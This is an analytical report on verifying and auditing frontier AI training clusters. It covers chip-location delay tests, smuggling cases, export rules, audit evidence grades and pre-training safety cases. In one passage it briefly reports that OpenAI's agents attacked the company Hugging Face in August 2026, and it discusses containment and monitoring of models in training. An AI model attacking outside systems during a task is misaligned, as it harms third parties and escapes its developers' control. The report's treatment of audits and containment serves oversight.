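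A modular data centre consists of containers or prefabricated units with their own cooling and power distribution. Suppose each container holds ten racks, or 720 chips, and draws about 1.7 MW. The reference cluster would fill about 140 containers, and moving them all would be conspicuous. Five containers would draw less than 9 MW, which is below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can usually detect a data centre. Moving a container also leaves its contents unchanged, so the serial numbers, firmware and door seals would all pass inspection at the new site.

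A change of user leaves the fewest traces, because an operator can assign chips to another account in minutes without changing the building, the chip count or the power draw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot legally import the chips. The user can also change without a new contract if a foreign company buys the existing customer.

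### Chips that turned up in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. Shipping these chips to China has always required a US licence. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, one of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan, and the loan papers included a serial number. Reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had claimed that such racks, which can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, were too big to smuggle.

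The serial number identified the rack's maker but not the route the rack had taken. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought it. The company later confirmed that the servers had originally gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

The Shanghai site has links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and in November the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had moved this hardware. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial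 cooperation", according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

The records of Megaspeed's purchases also conflict. NVIDIA says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found later imports. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) puts them at $787 million. LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's shipments and what NVIDIA told the US authorities, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Huang as saying that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. A gap between two counts does not show where the chips are, or even that any are missing, because the counts may use different units. Counting each GB200 as two chips instead of one doubles the total.

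The overall scale of smuggling is also uncertain, though US officials believe it is worth billions of dollars. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, documented $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. It also linked $4.6 billion in purchases to Megaspeed, but a purchase is not evidence of diversion. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but the charges have yet to be tested in court.

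### Locating a chip by delay

A remote check can limit how far away a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes:

maximum distance = half the reply time × signal speed

If the reply returns in 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Light in fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres if the signal ran through fibre all the way. An inspector who needs a guarantee should use the larger figure, because radio and laser links through the air can be faster than fibre.

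Suppose a rack should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the reference server is across the strait in Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 25 milliseconds. If the rack replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Shanghai.

A slow reply says much less about a rack's location than a fast one, because the owner, a busy network or an indirect route can add delay. If a rack in Johor takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the test shows only that it is within 4,500 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Shanghai. Nobody can shorten the time the signal needs to travel, so the server should repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

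The measured delay includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 5 milliseconds, the true limit is 150 kilometres, not 750. The inspector may subtract those 4 milliseconds only if the chip cannot sign any faster. Otherwise, an owner could speed up the signing and use the saved time to hide a greater distance.

The test works best when the forbidden territory is far away. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied in less than 0.9 milliseconds. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but it cannot identify the building. Moving a chip 20 kilometres further from a server adds only 0.2 milliseconds to a reply through fibre, which ordinary variation in network traffic can easily hide.

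The result also depends on two things the owner must not control. The first is the reference server. If the owner could alter its clock or secretly move it to Shanghai, they could make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. The inspector therefore needs to check the server's location and either run the server or trust whoever does.

The second is the chip's key, which must be impossible to copy. With copied keys, one ordinary computer in Johor could answer for thousands of chips in Shanghai. If each key stays inside its chip, the computer in Johor can only forward the question to Shanghai, and the added delay shows that the chip is not in Johor. Leading companies' hardware security has been breached before, so the key is probably the weakest part of the method.

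### Registries, seals and repeat visits

Other methods can supply what the delay test lacks.

| Method | What it establishes | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay test | The chip is within a certain distance | Extract the key, or disconnect the chip |
| Registry of serial numbers | Who should have the chip | Fail to report a sale, or copy a label |
| Seal | Nobody has opened the rack or container | Move it unopened, or forge the seal |
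| Repeat inspection | The chip is in this building today | Move it between visits |

A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and address, and is updated with every sale. It would have helped in the Shanghai case, where the maker of the rack knew its first buyer but outsiders had to ask. Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its chips. However, the rack's serial number became known only because a borrower put it in a loan document. If a smuggler pays in cash and removes the labels, there is nothing to check against the registry.

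Seals are cheap and work without a network connection. An inspector puts a numbered seal on each rack and checks on the next visit that it is intact. A seal on a modular data centre also needs to be anchored to the foundation, because otherwise someone could move the whole container without breaking the seal.

Inspections locate hardware most exactly but leave long gaps between visits. If a rack is absent for 30 days in a year, one visit on a random day has an 8% chance of falling during the absence. Four random visits have about a 29% chance, and 12 have about 64%. Weekly delay tests would take place at least four times during the absence. If the rack never returns, inspectors will find out at the next visit, though perhaps only after it has been used elsewhere for months.

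The methods are therefore stronger together. A chip that is switched off or under repair cannot answer a delay test, so some chips will normally not respond. If 1% of the reference cluster's chips were offline at any time, 1,000 would not respond, enough to hide the removal of 13 racks. The inspector can ask the owner to produce a random sample of the unresponsive chips within two days, then compare their serial numbers with the registry.

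### What Fleet Intelligence checks

NVIDIA offers a partial version of such remote checks in Fleet Intelligence, its data-centre monitoring software introduced in 2025. According to NVIDIA's May 2026 technical post, a small program, or agent, on each server sends data about its GPUs and CPUs to a cloud service. The service keeps an inventory, checks the hardware's health and raises alerts. The agent uses DCGM, the same diagnostic software used in the tests of new servers.

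Fleet Intelligence also supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot attest it. An inspector has less reason to trust a report about Hopper chips, because the report depends on software the customer runs.

Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates location from GPU data and network delay. NVIDIA has not said how it will verify locations during government audits or when the new requirement takes effect, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether an owner could defeat the check by falsifying the data. An assessor should ask who measures the delay, because a measurement by the customer's server is much weaker evidence than one by an independent reference server.

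Use of the software was voluntary at first. NVIDIA then reportedly began to require it of cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for failing to comply.

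NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as the reference cluster alone. It does not say what share of all its chips this is. The 100,000 GPUs are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips from all makers in Epoch AI's count. The share of NVIDIA's own chips must be higher but is probably still small. The figure is also weak evidence about smuggling, because most of these customers presumably joined by choice and a smuggler had no reason to.

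Even full coverage by location checks would not show who uses the chips. A rack in Johor could pass every check while a company in Shanghai rents all 72 of its GPUs.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in the *Business Standard* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act is likely to become law.

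*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version's definition of the mechanism, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement, and could require only techniques that are feasible at that time. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, chips could be exported without such a mechanism until December 2027.

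Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The example of the crew that moves 20 racks a day supports this concern. But the wording does not prevent unannounced visits, so much will depend on the department's detailed rules. The bill would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion. This reporting could matter as much as the location check, because makers and distributors are often the first to see a suspicious order.

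### Rules for renting chips out

Other rules apply to the user. In November, BIS (2026) announced restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, to stop companies avoiding the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

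Anyone who supplies chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives such customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or four GB300 racks exceed the limit.

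Four racks are about 0.3% of the reference cluster. The limit is far below what a frontier run needs, since the 223 GB300 chips that just exceed it would take almost 80 years to complete the reference run. Such a low limit makes it harder to assemble a lot of compute from many small rentals. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which helps to catch runs spread over several sites. But a customer that rented 200 of these chips from each of ten unconnected companies would apparently stay below the limit at each one.

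The rule also applies to hardware that stays in place, since chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Enforcement depends on records. A seller must collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An assessor can check customers' bills against the chips' working hours, just as with declared jobs. If 2% of the reference cluster's hours have no named customer, the unexplained time is equivalent to 2,000 chips, about nine times the limit.

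A simple majority test would be much too lenient. BIS also reads an older rule as restricting data centres whose main user is a covered company, and NVIDIA has told neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. A site like the reference cluster could stay within that share and still rent 49,000 chips to Chinese clients, about 220 times the new limit.

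The rule has gaps and may not survive in its present form. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, and that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over such services. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position Morrison Foerster considers contestable. The defence bill may settle part of the dispute, since another measure attached to it, the AI Overwatch Act, also restricts remote access by Chinese AI companies.

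### Privacy, security, cost and coverage

Customers may not want a chip maker or a foreign government to know where their hardware is or how they use it. For a site as visible as the reference cluster, usage is more sensitive than location, because data on how busy each GPU is could reveal when a developer starts a large run. A delay test needs only a signed number and a time, so a regulator could require the test without the health monitoring. Fleet Intelligence currently combines the two, although Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

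NVIDIA raised the security objection in August 2025, when politicians suggested that exported chips should have a switch to disable them remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's reply that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". This is a strong argument against a kill switch, because an attacker who took control of it could stop a whole cluster, but a weaker one against a location check that can only respond to queries. Converge Digest, a trade publication, describes Fleet Intelligence as read-only and unable to change a GPU's settings, and NVIDIA planned to publish the agent's code so that customers could inspect it.

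Location is harder to verify at SL5 sites, because chips on the isolated network could neither respond to a distant server nor report to NVIDIA's cloud. Inspectors could instead install a sealed reference server inside the building and read its results during visits. The delay test would then show that the chips were near that server, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the server had not moved.

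Eastland reports that an industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. NVIDIA's requirement has since weakened the claim about feasibility, although no public test shows how well the location check resists cheating. The direct cost should be small. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* quotes Lambda, a cloud company, as saying that the software needed "minimal setup", but Lambda is a customer, so its assessment isn't independent. Following up on chips that don't report would cost more because it takes labor. If the sample from the reference cluster contained 100 chips and a technician needed 30 minutes to find each one, every check would take 50 hours of work.

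The objection about coverage is the most serious. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, most older chips cannot attest themselves to Fleet Intelligence, and millions of chips are already in use. A chip that stops responding may be in Shanghai or in a repair shop. But location checks can be useful without finding the stolen chip. If all 72 chips of a rack in Malaysia stopped responding on the same day, inspectors could visit within the week and ask the registered owner to show them the rack.

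## Who audits, what the report says and when it expires

The developer, the owner and a lender may all want the reference cluster to pass its tests, so how far an outsider can trust the results depends on who does the assessment and what that person gains or loses by it.

| Possible auditor | Access | Competence | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Everything about the run, but not always the rented building | Strongest on training speed | They want to start on time |
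| Hardware vendor | Chips, firmware and diagnostics | Strong on its own products, weak on the building | It wants to close the sale and avoid warranty claims |
| Lender's engineer | Whatever the loan contract grants | Construction, power, counting equipment | The lender wants sound collateral and may lose little if someone steals the model |
| Security assessor | Whatever the client allows | Attacks and defences, rarely training speed | The assessor may want the client's next contract |
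| Government body | Whatever the law grants within its territory | Varies, often with few specialists | It should protect the public but may face political pressure |

No single party can do the whole audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the auditing institute AVERI and many other organisations, suggests that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors with different skills. At the reference cluster, the lender's engineer could check the power supply and count the chips, a security firm could test the controls, and the developer's staff could run the trial while an outsider watches. A vendor's evidence is most convincing when it goes against the vendor's interest, such as a report that its own chips are faulty.

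To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and audit firms would have to observe a waiting period. The proposal also calls for new ways of paying auditors, because most now depend on the companies they examine.

### Four grades of evidence

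An auditor can accept a statement, read a document, witness a test or take an independent measurement. Suppose the owner claims that every server runs approved firmware:

1. In a statement, the security manager confirms this in writing. The letter mainly establishes who is responsible if the claim is false.
2. As a document, the owner provides the attestation log. An auditor can look for gaps in it, but someone may have altered it.
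3. In a witnessed test, the owner's staff run the attestation on servers that the auditor has picked. The result is current, but the owner still controls the computer that checks the signatures.
4. In an independent measurement, the auditor's own computer sends the random numbers and checks the signatures. To cheat, the owner would have to defeat the chips' security.

A calculated result is only as reliable as its least reliable input. MFU, for example, depends on both the time each training step takes and the number of parameters in the model. If an auditor times every step independently but takes the parameter count from the developer's statement, the MFU still depends partly on that statement.

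Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of a whole company. At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks or a few months and rely partly on written statements. The second level adds staff interviews, samples of training logs, and records of how the company allocates its chips. Audits at these two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception. The top two levels address deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider them not yet feasible.

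A single site is easier to audit than a company. An auditor can already connect a power meter or choose which racks to open. Auditors still rely mostly on statements and documents for claims that something does not exist, such as a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

### What a usable report contains

A reader who was not present needs six things from the report:

- **Scope and date:** which halls, networks and storage systems the auditor tested, and when.
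- **Configuration:** the versions of firmware and software, the security settings, and any other customers active at the time.
- **Methods:** how each test worked, who ran it, and the grade of evidence.
- **Results:** each value next to the threshold that the parties had agreed beforehand.
- **Failures and waivers:** every failed test, including those that passed on a second attempt. A waiver, which is a decision to accept a failure, needs a reason, an end date and the name of whoever approved it.
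- **Gaps:** what nobody examined, such as the cooling on a hot day or the shielding inside the walls.

If the report doesn't list what the audit left out, readers may take a pass for part of the site as a pass for all of it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. In one of their examples, a company protects its public service well but leaves its training systems and stored weights exposed.

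A list of failed security controls would also help an attacker. Under the proposal, the board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The company may correct factual errors before publication but may not influence the conclusions.

### When part of the cluster fails

Suppose 2,000 of the reference cluster's 25,000 servers (8%) fail their tests. One security control also fails, because a single administrator can export a checkpoint from one of the storage systems. Technicians can repair 250 servers a day and fix the control in two days. The run should take 66 days, and the deadline allows 70.

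| Choice | Effect on the failed servers | Effect on the failed control |
|---|---|---|
| Start smaller | The run loses at most 0.8 days of work | None |
| Start later | An eight-day wait; the run ends four days late | A two-day wait; the run ends two days early |
| Start with a condition | Repaired servers must pass their tests before they join | Nobody can export anything until the control passes |

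The developer should deal with the failed servers by starting the run on only 90,000 chips, in 180 replicas, and keeping the other 2,000 healthy chips as spares. Waiting eight days for all the repairs would leave the cluster idle at a cost of about $44 million. But before starting, the developer has to know why the servers failed, because if most of them came from one delivery, the rest of that delivery may fail during the run.

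Starting with fewer replicas does not help with the control, because every replica holds all the weights. The developer can wait two days or begin with the export function switched off on that storage system. The second option is acceptable if the auditor confirms that no one person can switch the function back on. The condition also needs a deadline and a consequence, for example that training stops if the control has not passed a witnessed retest within five days. By then the run would be less than 8% complete, so the weights would be worth much less to a thief than the finished model, though the training code would already be as valuable as it would be later.

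OpenAI faced similar choices in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI let work continue in environments that met its new security requirements and paused many other jobs until it had moved and upgraded their environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and trained at a smaller scale in the meantime. A smaller run helps when the danger comes from the model's behaviour, because the developer can study that behaviour before the model becomes more capable.

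### When the result expires

An audit describes one configuration of a cluster, and most changes to the cluster affect only some of the findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

| Event | Results that lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware on every server | Speed, correctness, list of approved firmware | Attestation and a trial on the whole cluster |
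| Replaced servers | Inventory and tests of those servers | Component tests and attestation of the new ones |
| New tenant | Network speed, separation of customers' data | A trial with both customers active, and a search for leftover data |
| Added site | Total capacity, security level of the run | All tests at the new site and on the link |
| Changed power or cooling equipment | Integrated test | The same test for every part the change affects |
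| Start of training with tools | Limits on outgoing connections | Tests from inside the agents' environment |
| Newly discovered security flaw | Every control that relies on the faulty part | Those controls, after the fix |

If the reference cluster has 48 failures a day and one in ten requires a new server, technicians will replace more than 300 servers during the run. Unless someone updates the inventory in the audit report, it will be wrong for about 1.3% of the cluster by the end of the run.

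Each new trial of the whole cluster costs about $11 million, so developers have good reason to freeze all versions before the run and allow only urgent security fixes.

Extra monitoring can slow a training run considerably. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. If a reinforcement-learning job spends 70% of its compute on generating answers, monitoring all of them at that rate would add 14% to the job's total compute.

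Some results become outdated without any event, since chips age, coolant corrodes pipes and staff leave. Each result therefore needs an expiry date too.

### What the rules require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

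The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reference run would use five times that many. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe the methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

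The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety requirements, which include publishing and following a safety framework. That framework has to cover the protection of unreleased weights, so the audit would probably cover some of the training cluster's security, but it would not cover power, chips or the network. The law doesn't tie the audit to the start of a run, so a 66-day run could begin and end between two annual audits. The developer is responsible for the audit, not a company that only rents out the site.

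The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for an outside auditor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls on its models work during training and deployment. A separate committee of the board receives the findings. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord could lead an auditor to examine the barriers around a model in training, but it does not require anyone to approve a data centre before training begins.

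European law comes closest to regulating the infrastructure itself. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply, and Brundage and colleagues rate information security as fully included in it. But Article 55 does not require an outside assessor to accept a site before training begins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets the European and Californian rules, applies its risk assessments to released models and some internal use.

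All these duties fall on developers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the NIST draft on data-centre security puts more emphasis on site operators' obligations. However, private companies do not have to follow the draft.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further than any of these rules on timing. It proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star"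 and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu, describes a procedure in which the training team writes the safety case and a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent. The training team must respond. Senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors receive enough access to check the argument. If someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

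The safety case covers how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, containment includes the research infrastructure, which developers should attack with versions of the model from the run itself. The proposal therefore covers part of the security assessment before use, but not power or capacity. It also leaves out pre-training.

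The decision stays with the company's managers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, and doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI also held that frontier training should take place without live internet access. This is the company's own account, and outsiders have little evidence yet of how strictly its managers use their vetoes.

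### Whether assessment before use should be mandatory

The main argument for legally requiring an audit before the run is that a later audit may come too late. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and some faults in a finished building are very expensive to correct. A common rule would also ease the pressure on a careful developer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a proposal for shared safety thresholds, argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

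Delay is a serious objection. Leaving the finished cluster idle for 30 days while an authority considered the test results would cost $165 million. A 48-hour trial costs much less, about 3% of the reference run's $350 million.

Waits like this are likely when nobody has defined the standard. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that this voluntary programme became a licensing system in practice, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to pass. The same could happen with data centres. A law could reduce the risk by publishing the thresholds in advance and setting a deadline for the authority's answer.

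Secrecy is easier to manage. In Illinois, developers can require auditors to work on site and can restrict what they copy or take away. This lowers the risk of a leak but does not remove it.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because owners can prepare for whatever is on a fixed list. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and create a body to oversee them. But this takes more expertise than following a checklist, and people with that expertise are scarce. Hyperdimensional describes the same shortage in the US government, where few officials had experience of frontier AI. If a law increased demand for assessments faster than the profession could grow, many assessments would probably be superficial.

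Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that rigorous methods could take decades to develop, and that companies should adopt imperfect ones early and revise them often. For infrastructure, this could mean starting with a short list of mandatory tests that lapses after two years unless the authority renews it.

That list need not include everything a developer tests. If the reference cluster trains too slowly, the developer and its lenders bear most of the loss, so they already have a strong reason to check. A site that disconnects from the grid or lets someone steal a dangerous model harms people who had no part in the contract. The case for a legal requirement is therefore strongest for ride-through, load swings and security, and weak for MFU and goodput.
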